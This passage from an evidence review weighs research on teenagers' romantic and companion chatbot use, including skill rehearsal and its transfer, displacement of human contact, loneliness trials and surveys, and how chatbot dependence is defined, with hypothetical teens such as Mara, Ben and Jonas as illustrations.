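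GPT-4 is an old model by now, and Mara could ask for a stubborn Theo. A chatbot can therefore offer realistic resistance, but only if the user asks for it or the developer builds it in. A company that sells a chatbot boyfriend has less reason to make him difficult than a team that teaches conflict resolution, and Robb and Mann say companions tend to agree with users instead of challenging them.

### Working out what one wants

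A chatbot needs to do much less to help with self-exploration. One user in the Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues wrote that talking with Replika felt safe and had helped them figure out what they did and did not want from a relationship. Another had tried out different pronouns on Character.AI, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person and helped the user realize that their assigned gender did not fit.

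The question of whether skills carry over to other people mostly does not apply to these accounts, because the users learned about themselves. The user who tried new pronouns, for example, did not have to become good at anything. A chatbot might also be better for such experiments than a friend, who may be surprised, gossip, or remember one that the teenager has since abandoned.

However, people can enjoy things in fiction that they would hate in life. Mara may love a scene in which Theo is jealous because she decides how it ends. If she concludes that she wants a jealous boyfriend, she has misread her enjoyment. A user's conclusions about their gender or desires may be right, but the chatbot can't confirm them, and they remain guesses until the user has tried them in ordinary life.

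Roleplay can also change how teenagers behave without their meaning it to. Some users said their personality outside the app had shifted toward the characters they played, which Namvarpour and colleagues call "identity bleed." One had come to resemble these characters to an uncomfortable degree. This gives the rehearsal argument some support, since it suggests that habits from roleplay can carry over to daily life. But a boy who spends months playing a commanding duke might become more confident with girls, or he might only become more overbearing.

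### What teenagers say they have carried over

The most direct testimony for the rehearsal argument comes from a user in the same study, who said that practicing romantic conversations on Character.AI "gave me the confidence to tell my crush that I liked him." This fits the argument, but it is one anonymous person's explanation of their own confidence, and they might have told him anyway. The researchers also inferred the age of everyone they quote.

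Robb and Mann's survey has far more respondents, but its question about practice doesn't measure how often practice works. In the survey, 39% of companion users said they had carried a practiced skill into real life. They most often named starting conversations (18% of all companion users), giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%), while 11% named apologizing or resolving conflicts. Girls reported carrying over a skill more often than boys did (45% to 34%).

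Another 60% said they did not use companions to practice social skills, and 1% gave some other answer. The published list of answers has no option for teenagers who had practiced a skill but never used it with anyone. Taken literally, the results would mean that almost everyone who practiced a skill went on to use it, which is hard to believe. A teenager whose practice had led nowhere probably chose "I don't use AI companions to practice," or overlooked the word "practiced" and ticked a skill they already had. When asked to choose up to three reasons for using companions, fewer than 10% included practicing social skills.

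A later survey found similar numbers practicing. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 40% had practiced conversations or social skills with it. The figure was 46% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes and 36% among those who hardly ever or never did. It was 47% among those who found it harder to make friends and 37% among those who did not find it hard at all. So the children with the most to gain practice somewhat more, though practicing is common among sociable children too. The survey didn't cover what they practiced or whether it helped.

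### Trials of practice with chatbots

No trial has tested whether romantic roleplay improves teenagers' relationships. The nearest evidence comes from programs that teach social skills, many of them for autistic people, who may find unwritten social rules hard to follow. Researchers in this field have long worried that skills learned in one situation may not transfer to others.

Skills learned in training can carry over to daily life. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, reviewed nine randomized trials in which young autistic children had learned a communication skill. In eight of them, the children used the skill to some extent with other people, in other places or in other activities. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies in which the realism of the training was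 among the best predictors of transfer. This suggests that romantic roleplay would transfer better than flashcard drills, and that texting Theo would help Mara more with texting Daniel than with speaking to him in a corridor.

The most relevant trial included teenagers and tested participants with a person. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues studied 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Half used a chatbot called Noora while the rest waited. Noora presents a remark such as "My current job is too stressful" and asks whether it is positive, neutral or negative. The user types or speaks a reply. Noora grades the reply, explains the grade and, if the reply lacked empathy, shows a better one. The researchers asked users to do ten of these exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

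Before and after, each participant talked by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist who worked remarks of this kind into the conversation. The Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51%, while the waiting group's went from 29% to 31%. In all but two of the final conversations, the specialist didn't know which group the participant was in.

The improvement is impressive for a month's practice, but the trial's design weakens the evidence. After a technical fault, the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with ten others matched to the waiting group, so assignment was no longer fully random. The Noora group also began with lower scores and had more room to improve, but it still finished about 20 percentage points ahead of the others. The skill was small, since "Bummer" counted as an empathetic reply to bad news.

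A second study tested Noora in the workplace. Job coaches slipped emotional remarks into everyday conversation with three autistic interns aged 19 to 22, Dolan (2026) reports in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*. All three replied with more empathy soon after they began using the program. One intern's rate rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%.

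Noora has little in common with a chatbot boyfriend. It can't hold an open-ended conversation, it corrects the user, and it is meant to make conversations with people easier. In *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Lynn Koegel told Scientific American that the team was not trying to make the AI "a friend or a companion." The trials support practicing what to say, at least when a program grades the responses.

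Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to practice on simulated patients either with or without comments on their replies. In a 75-minute session, those who received comments got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient said. Those who only practiced did not, and their empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. Software scored the messages, and the study didn't test the counselors with real clients.

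The researchers' explanation applies uncomfortably well to Theo. Their simulated patients responded skeptically to hasty advice, and the counselors learned to give less of it. But the patients reacted much the same to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so counselors who had no other feedback gradually stopped showing empathy. If Theo is equally loving whether or not Mara asks about his day, she may stop asking too.

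*Rehearsal* reports a better result with real people. Its developers gave 40 adults a short video and a list of strategies for resolving conflicts, and had half of them also practice on simulated opponents. Each participant then argued by chat with a researcher who didn't know who had practiced. Those who had practiced used about twice as many cooperative strategies and 67% fewer competitive ones, such as threats, but did no better on a quiz about the strategies. The comparison group had no practice partner, so the study doesn't show whether practicing with a chatbot works as well as role-playing with a friend.

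Studies of social anxiety tend to measure only what participants say about themselves. Exposure therapy has people face a feared situation repeatedly until they fear it less, and a chatbot can act out these situations. *VChatter* (2025) followed ten people for six days, and they reported less anxiety and avoidance. In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026), 19 people found a chatbot's scripts helpful for preparing for parties and job interviews. Of 34 autistic adults who tried the roleplay program described in *SocialWise* (2026), half named less anxiety in real conversations as a benefit, though some may have completed only one roleplay before they answered. None of the three studies reports how participants behaved with another person.

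Simulations for teenagers can have the same gap between confidence and behavior. *Efficacy of the Virtual Reality Intervention VR FestLab on Alcohol Refusal Self-Efficacy* evaluates a virtual party for adolescents by measuring how confident they feel about refusing a drink. A 15-year-old can feel very confident about refusing and still accept a drink from a boy she likes.

### The displacement objection

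Critics also object that roleplay may replace encounters from which teenagers would have learned more. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues, including two high school students, make this case in *How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health*, a 2026 article in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health. According to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they argue that teenagers learn to manage emotions, settle conflicts and set boundaries through emotionally charged exchanges with friends, partners and family. A chatbot lets teenagers avoid the difficult exchanges. Ha and colleagues call replacing conversations with people with AI "relational displacement."

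One example from the students consulted is a teenager who argues with a partner and then asks a chatbot for validation. Suppose Mara has a fight with Daniel and spends the evening with her chatbot, Theo, who agrees that Daniel was unfair. She feels better and never has the awkward conversation in which she might have heard Daniel's side. This is displacement even if she spends as many hours with Daniel as before, because the chatbot has replaced an important conversation between them.

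The mechanism is plausible, but the university's article does not fully support its headline. The evidence the university describes consists of surveys of how many teenagers use AI and conversations with students about their concerns, neither of which shows that users' skills have suffered.

Defenders of roleplay can reply that it may add to human contact without replacing any. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent more time with companions. This is reassuring about most teenagers, but it doesn't rule out displacement. A boy who has cut his time with friends from twenty hours a week to ten may still spend more time with them than with a chatbot. A third of users had at some point discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. This may be displacement, though some of them might otherwise have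 told nobody.

Another reply is that some teenagers have no one to practice with. A gay boy in a small town may know of no other boy he could safely flirt with, and a girl who is often in the hospital may miss the parties where her classmates pair off. Telling them to practice with people doesn't help much. Ha and colleagues partly agree. They think AI may offer guidance to teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counseling. Roleplay with a chatbot is imperfect practice, but these teenagers may have no other way to practice, at least until they leave home.

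*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a child loses an artificial companion. The experiment involved 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a talking desktop robot at home. Half kept it for eight weeks, and the parents of the others put it away. The children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those who lost it improved more in social motivation, empathy and recognizing emotions from pictures of eyes.

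Displacement may explain this improvement, but so may extra activities with caregivers. Of the 18 families who put the robot away and completed the study, 11 reported more shared activities led by a parent or other caregiver, such as reading or playing outside. Parents also rated their children's motivation and empathy, knowing whether their child still had the robot. Meng and colleagues didn't log how the children spent their time, and they treat displacement as a hypothesis. The study also involved young autistic children with a toy penguin, so its findings may not apply to teenagers' romantic roleplay. The result does show that a companion can comfort a child without improving how the child gets on with people.

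### A rehearsed invitation

Ben is 15 and shy, and he wants to ask Elif, who sits near him in chemistry, to the school's film night on Friday. On Monday evening he has a chatbot play a girl he is asking out. His invitation is six sentences long and includes two apologies. By Wednesday he has cut it to "Are you going to film night? Do you want to go with me?" He has also had the character turn him down and practiced answering, "No problem, see you in chemistry."

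In one version of the story, Ben asks Elif on Thursday, and she says she has to babysit. He has to work out whether she is turning down Friday or turning down him, and he can't press a button to get a different reply. He says his line about chemistry, and it comes out reasonably well. Practicing with the chatbot gave him the words and perhaps the nerve, but he learns about uncertainty and disappointment from Elif.

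In the other version, Ben feels sick on Thursday morning and decides he isn't ready. That evening he rehearses again, the character says yes, and he feels much better. That relief rewards the delay, so he is more likely to put it off again. Film night passes, and by March he is comfortable inviting the character to almost anything but still has not spoken to Elif.

Whether the chatbot has harmed him in this version depends on what he would have done without it. If he would never have asked her, he has only lost some evenings, but if he would have blurted out all six sentences on Tuesday, he has missed his chance because he rehearsed instead.

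The two versions are identical until Thursday, so a parent can learn very little from how much Ben roleplays. It would be more useful to know whether he has picked a day to ask. A chatbot for practice could end the scene by prompting him to pick one, which would fit Ha and colleagues' suggestion that AI redirect teenagers toward people. But a company that earns more the longer he stays has a reason not to design its chatbot this way.

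### What a trial of transfer would measure

Studies need a comparison group to show whether rehearsal helps, because teenagers like Ben may sincerely credit the chatbot for invitations they would have made anyway. Suppose 100 shy teenagers rehearse an invitation, and the 30 who go on to make it all credit the chatbot. If 20 of the 100 would have made it without rehearsing, rehearsal led to 10 more invitations, but if 40 would have, it led to 10 fewer.

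A good trial would randomly assign shy teenagers who have someone in mind to rehearse with a chatbot, to rehearse with a friend, or to do neither. Some of those with a chatbot should get feedback and some should not, given what happened to the counselors' empathy. The researchers would then measure:

- whether each teenager had invited a real person within a month
- how they behaved in a live conversation with a trained peer who didn't know their group and who at some point disagreed or said no
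- whether that peer felt they had listened
- how much time they spent with people and with the chatbot, from diaries or phone records
- whether any gains lasted after several weeks without the chatbot

Confidence would be worth recording too, but only to see whether it predicted any of the rest.

Such a trial would need many more people than Noora's 30. If 20% of shy teenagers would make their invitation within a month anyway and rehearsal raised this to 35%, researchers would need about 140 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have trouble justifying assigning minors to a months-long chatbot romance. They could instead limit the roleplay to a single invitation, or ask some existing users to stop, as Meng and colleagues did.

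Ha is leading a study that will partly address this. Her team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will follow them for 18 months using data from the adolescents' phones. The researchers could ask the partners whether a boy who rehearses his apologies with a chatbot is better at making up after a fight. But if the teenagers choose how much to use AI, the study can't fully separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons some teenagers use them.

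## Comfort and loneliness

Even if Theo teaches Mara nothing about dating, he might make her less lonely. Talking to him might soothe her on a bad evening, or months of talking might leave her less lonely than she would otherwise have been. A chatbot boyfriend might also do either of these better than a chatbot friend. Experiments on adults provide good evidence that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. Studies lasting months point slightly towards more loneliness, but none is conclusive, and researchers have barely studied romantic use on its own.

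### Being lonely and being alone

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) defines loneliness as the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. This is different from being alone. A teenager can spend a Saturday alone with a novel without feeling lonely, yet feel lonely at a party where everyone else seems to have a best friend. Almost everyone is lonely at times, but persistent loneliness is associated with depression, anxiety and poor physical health.

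By this definition, Theo could make Mara less lonely by giving her some of the connection she wants or by leading her to want less of it from other people. If she wanted less, her score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve even if she saw her friends less. Researchers therefore need to measure how much time people spend with others as well as how lonely they feel.

### What fifteen minutes with a chatbot does

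De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned adults to spend 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same software after being told it was a person, and the researchers analyzed data only from those who believed this. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
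|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, but that person was a stranger from the same paid-survey website. The drop among YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance, but there were only 37 of them, so videos may well help a little too. People in the group that did nothing sat without a phone, a person or a pet and became lonelier, so almost any activity would look good by comparison.

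A larger experiment, with 1,381 adults, helps explain the relief. The researchers gave one language model three sets of instructions. It lowered loneliness by 8.7 points as a caring companion called Jessie and by 2.1 points as a formal assistant. Loneliness didn't change significantly when the model would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Jessie's users also felt much more "heard," scoring 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the formal assistant and 12 for the restricted version. Warm attention probably accounts for much of the relief, although the three versions also differed in name and in which topics they would discuss.

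De Freitas told Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief." For adults, these experiments support that well.

### Whether daily relief adds up

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 adults chatted with the companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Chatting lowered loneliness from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. Loneliness also declined from day to day in both groups, so the chatbot doesn't explain that decline. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring.

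Loneliness fell by about six points in each of seven chats, but the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If it had lasted, chatbot users should have been less lonely than the group without a chatbot even before they opened the app. Their loneliness before chatting averaged 36.6 over the whole week, while the other group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. De Freitas calls the relief temporary in the later article on AI companions and attachment.

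Temporary relief can still be worth having, for instance if it lets Mara sleep after a humiliating day at school. But loneliness also pushes people to look for company, much as hunger pushes them to look for food. Mara might message a friend on a lonely Friday evening, but she may not bother if Theo soothes her first. Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Mara might also find it easier to send the message once she is calmer. We can't tell from the 15-minute experiments which happens more often.

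Gallup's survey of people aged 15 to 22 offers a parallel. Gault reports that respondents who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people. But respondents with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often. Activities that feel equally helpful in the moment can have different effects over time.

### Lonely people who choose chatbots

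Gallup found greater loneliness among young people with AI companions. Chatbots could be making people lonely, or lonely people could be more likely to choose chatbots, which researchers call selection.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between teenagers who have a chatbot romance and those who don't. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 students at a school are lonely, and that 20% of the lonely students and 5% of the others have a chatbot romance. Each group then has 40 students with a chatbot romance. Half of the students with a chatbot romance are therefore lonely, compared with about 17% of the rest, even if the chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

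There is good reason to think that lonely people are more likely to seek out chatbots for company. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of app-store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* reports that students who used chatbots for social support were more likely to start these conversations when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. Gault quotes Gallup's researchers, who warn that their survey can't determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link.

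### What the four-week trial randomized

Random assignment avoids selection effects because participants don't choose which group they join. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 adults, with an average age of 40, use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant a way of communicating (typing, talking with a neutral voice or talking with a more expressive one) and a type of conversation (anything they liked, personal subjects such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal ones such as the history of technology).

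In an October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the type of chatbot nor the subject of conversation significantly affected loneliness or time spent with people. The original version, from March, reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed. But that analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and voice users tended to spend longer (5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4). Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can undo the balance that randomization creates, so the revised result is safer to rely on.

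The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialized less at the end, even compared with people who had started out the same. But the trial didn't randomize how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose that themselves, averaging about five minutes a day, with the heaviest user at nearly 28. If Mara were in the trial, a random draw would decide whether she typed or talked. Her decision to stay for 25 minutes a night in the third week might have more to do with a best friend who had stopped speaking to her.

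The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### How a cross-lagged study separates cause from selection

Researchers can't easily assign people to a year of companionship with a chatbot, so for longer periods they often rely on repeated surveys. In its simplest form, a cross-lagged study of loneliness and chatbot use estimates two equations, one for each direction:

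later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

Suppose Mara and Elif both rate their loneliness 4 out of 7 in January, but only Mara talks to a chatbot every day. If people like Mara tend to be lonelier in May than people like Elif, *b* is positive, and chatbot use predicts growing loneliness. If lonely people tend to increase their chatbot use more than others do by May, *d* is positive, and loneliness predicts growing use. Both can be positive at once, which would fit a vicious circle.

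This is better than a single survey, but it can still mislead. Perhaps Mara's best friend began to drift away in December. Mara talks to Theo more in January because of it, and is lonelier in May because the friendship has ended. Her chatbot use would have come before the rise in loneliness but not caused it.

Inaccurate answers can also create a false effect. Suppose Mara's loneliness score is usually 5, but she answered 4 in January because she was having a good day. By May she is back at 5 and seems to have become lonelier. If chatbot users are usually lonelier than non-users, a user who gives the same answer as a non-user in January is more likely to be having an unusually good day. Users' scores will then tend to rise even if the chatbot has no effect.

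In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn examined both directions over 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the study's four surveys, and 979 answered all four. Their average age was 40. In any one survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking companionship.

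Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and chatbot use predicted more isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

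Selection is therefore the better supported of the two, since it appeared with both measures. It is harder to say whether chatbots made people lonelier. The result for isolation is weaker because it relies on a single question, which is more vulnerable to the good-day problem. But the broader measure is more stable and may change too slowly to show a real effect within four months. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as moving or breaking up, though a questionnaire about such events would probably miss a friend who drifts away. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

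*Living with AI Companions* followed adult Character.AI users for about a year. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the follow-up. The negative link was indirect, through people who were still heavy users at the follow-up. They spent less time with others and had lower well-being. The study measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which changed first. The link was also very weak. For someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, the expected loss of well-being through continued use was about 0.03 standard deviations.

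### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires to study 3,451 active Replika users. The researchers collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They also followed three comparison groups, who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or neither. They matched users on how often they posted and on the language they used, including signs of loneliness and depression, which left 1,984 Replika users in the analysis. Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people then estimated what share of each user's posts sounded lonely.

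To estimate the effect of Replika, the researchers subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected everyone on Reddit equally. Relative to the other groups, the share of lonely posts among Replika users rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or roughly one extra lonely post in 200, and the share suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. These changes are small, although even a small rise in suicidal thoughts would be serious if Replika had caused it.

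However, most of the gap in loneliness seems to come from changes in the comparison groups. In the published averages, lonely language barely changed among Replika users (an increase of 0.03) but fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). The matching could have caused this, because the researchers had to match a lonely Replika user with, for example, a film fan whose posts had sounded just as lonely. Many of those film fans would have been lonely only temporarily, and their posts would have sounded less lonely as the feeling passed. If the Replika users' loneliness was more lasting, their posts would have stayed lonely whether or not they used Replika.

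Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says that many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a relationship had broken down. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that "over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit posts don't establish this, because they show how people write online, not how often they contact friends. The university adds that the findings don't definitively show whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

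### Whether chatbots help people with few friends

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature Human Behaviour, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI to test whether chatbots help people with few friends the most, as they should if they can stand in for friends. People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them that way had lower well-being (β = −0.48), measured with six questions, including one about loneliness.

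Stanford HAI's article about the study says that intense chatbot use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't support this. Companionship use went with lower well-being to about the same extent whether people had many friends or few. For intensity of use, the results point the other way. If network size is measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated link is:

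change in well-being with more intense use = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

This comes to 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. More intense use therefore went with *higher* well-being, particularly among people with few friends. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that a large network made less difference to the well-being of intense users, which follows from the same result. They suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but chatbots might equally make up in part for not having them.

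People with few friends had lower well-being overall, and using a chatbot for companionship didn't appear to make up for the lack of friends. The participants answered only one survey, so this doesn't show that the chatbots did harm. People with low well-being may have been more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

### Whether romance makes a difference

None of the experiments described here gave people a chatbot boyfriend or girlfriend. Jessie was caring and friendly, and the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT.

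The observational studies include romantic users but don't separate them from the rest. De Freitas and colleagues cite an estimate that around half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with it, so the Reddit study probably covers many such people. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate roleplay in 68% of the chat sessions that users gave them, but they grouped romantic partners with friends when they analyzed well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, only about 3% of the 331 people who were still using chatbots, or around 11 people, described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner, which is too few to draw conclusions about romance.

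Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, notes that research on romantic use is new and relies on observation, not randomized trials. Grohol cites a survey by Willoughby and colleagues in which romantic use of AI was not rare among young adults in the United States and was not concentrated in any one demographic group. A survey like this can show whether romantic users are more depressed than other people, but not whether the romance made them depressed, because depressed people may also be more likely to look for affection from a chatbot.

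Romance could plausibly comfort people more than friendship does. A girl with plenty of friends can still be lonely for a boyfriend, and Grohol suggests that a romantic chatbot can make someone feel desired. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man who had lost his girlfriend. He chose a celebrity character who resembled her, told it everything and liked its positive replies.

But romance could also interfere more with other relationships. Mara can go out with Daniel without conflict if Theo is only a friend. If Theo is her boyfriend, she may feel that going out with Daniel betrays Theo. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt this way about pursuing someone at school. Researchers would have to compare romantic and friendly versions of the same chatbot to find out which effect is larger.

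### Whether adults' results apply to teenagers

Almost all of this evidence comes from adults, often middle-aged ones. Participants averaged about 40 years old in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the four-week trial, and Folk and Dunn's surveys. The Character.AI users in the year-long study were younger, with a median age of 27 at the start, but all were at least 18. PsyPost reports that students who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time, but this finding concerns social use in general. None of the studies described here followed teenagers through a chatbot romance.

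The short-term relief probably applies to teenagers too. It seems to depend on feeling heard, which matters to teenagers and adults alike. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt closer to a warm chatbot than to an impersonal one. Teenagers may also have fewer alternatives late at night, when their friends are asleep and they don't want to wake their parents.

The long-term results are less likely to apply to teenagers, because their social lives are organized differently. An adult who lives alone and stops calling friends may go days without a real conversation. Mara sees her classmates five days a week whatever she does with Theo in the evening, which limits how isolated she can become. However, she is still learning how to make friends, and friendships at her age can form or dissolve within a term. If she spends her first two months at a new school talking mostly to Theo, her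 classmates may have settled into groups by then. An adult who already has a few old friends has less to lose by socializing less for a few months.

A study of teenagers would also need to be large. If 8% of them use chatbots romantically, as in Robb and Mann's survey, a sample of 1,000 would include about 80 romantic users. If those users stayed in the study at the same rate as Folk and Dunn's participants, only about 36 would answer all four surveys. Researchers would do better to recruit several thousand teenagers, or to seek out romantic users and match them with similar teenagers who don't use chatbots this way. The surveys would also need to be less than four months apart, since many teenage romances, with people or chatbots, could begin and end between two surveys.

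## Dependence

Dependence is use that a person cannot control and continues despite harm. Suppose Mara talks to Theo, a chatbot, for three hours every night. She is dependent if she can't cut down when she tries to, and if the chats are harming something important, such as her sleep, schoolwork or friendships. The hours alone don't make her dependent, since some teenagers spend as long on the violin or on the phone to a boyfriend.

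Attachment is also different from dependence. Mara could turn to Theo whenever she is upset and miss him on vacation, yet still put her phone down at eleven. A boy who chats with thirty characters a week may be unable to stop even if he is attached to none of them.

### The addiction account

Some researchers treat dependence on chatbots as a behavioral addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity instead of a drug. They usually rely on six components proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, summarize:

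- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad when they can't do it.
- **Conflict:** it interferes with the rest of their life.
- **Relapse:** they try to cut down and go back to it.

The first four also describe being in love. If Mara fell for Daniel, she would think about him all day, feel better after seeing him, want to see him more each week and be miserable when he went away. Only conflict and relapse come close to describing harm and loss of control. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder is stricter because it requires impaired control, growing priority given to gaming over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months.

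Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt that the category is useful, because there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives.

### The compensatory-use account

The rival account is that people go online to escape difficulties or relieve a bad mood, and that heavy use is a response to something missing from their lives. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* applies this idea to companion chatbots. Lonely people may use them as safe, always available substitutes for human company rather than for novelty or entertainment.

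Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may start chatting to escape a problem and later find it hard to stop. They differ on why the person keeps chatting. If the reason is an unmet need, use should fall once the person meets that need in another way, whereas if chatting has itself become hard to stop, use should continue even after the original problem is gone.

If wanting an exciting story counts as an unmet need, the compensatory account applies to every hobby and explains very little. The account is more useful when researchers specify the need, such as having someone to talk to at night, because they can then check whether meeting it reduces use.

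### Two teenagers with the same hours

Jonas, like Mara, is 16 and spends 21 hours a week in a romance with a chatbot.

| Component | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Plans the next scene on the bus | Thinks about his character through most lessons |
| Mood modification | Cheers up when she chats after a bad day | Can't calm down any other way |
| Tolerance | Went from one hour to three as the story grew | Went from one hour to three |
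| Withdrawal | Missed Theo for a day on a camping trip | Is anxious whenever his phone is out of reach |
| Conflict | Sleeps eight hours and sees her friends | Sleeps five hours and has stopped seeing his friends |
| Relapse | Has never tried to stop | Has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it |

Mara shows at least a mild form of four components, so a questionnaire that only counted them could make her look dependent. She differs from Jonas in the last two rows. She has never tried to stop, so nobody knows whether she could. Two weeks without the app would help answer that, especially if she chose the break herself.

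Jonas has a problem by the definition of dependence, whichever account is right. But suppose his friends dropped him in October, he began sleeping badly, and he downloaded the app in November because he was awake anyway. Then the chats didn't cause his isolation, and if his parents just took away his phone, he would still be awake at two in the morning, with nobody to talk to. The compensatory account fits him well if he makes new friends in the spring and the chats dwindle, but the addiction account fits better if he turns down invitations to keep chatting.

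### What teenagers on Reddit described

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about teenagers. The Drexel University team presented it at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. It has the same lead author as the larger Reddit study of perceived reciprocity but is a separate study.

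The researchers searched Character.AI's Reddit community for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict," "obsess" and "quit." A language model picked out posts apparently written by people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher then looked for each of Griffiths's components in the posts and discussed the decisions with the team. The table gives the main forms they found, and one post can appear in several rows.

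| Component | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Conflict | 60 frustrated by their own use; 40 putting the app before everything else |
| Salience | 43 attached to a character; 30 using the app obsessively |
| Withdrawal | 22 upset by changes to the app; 5 still thinking about it after quitting |
| Tolerance | 13 whose use began innocently and grew; 5 needing more time or deeper engagement |
| Relapse | 15 quitting and coming back |
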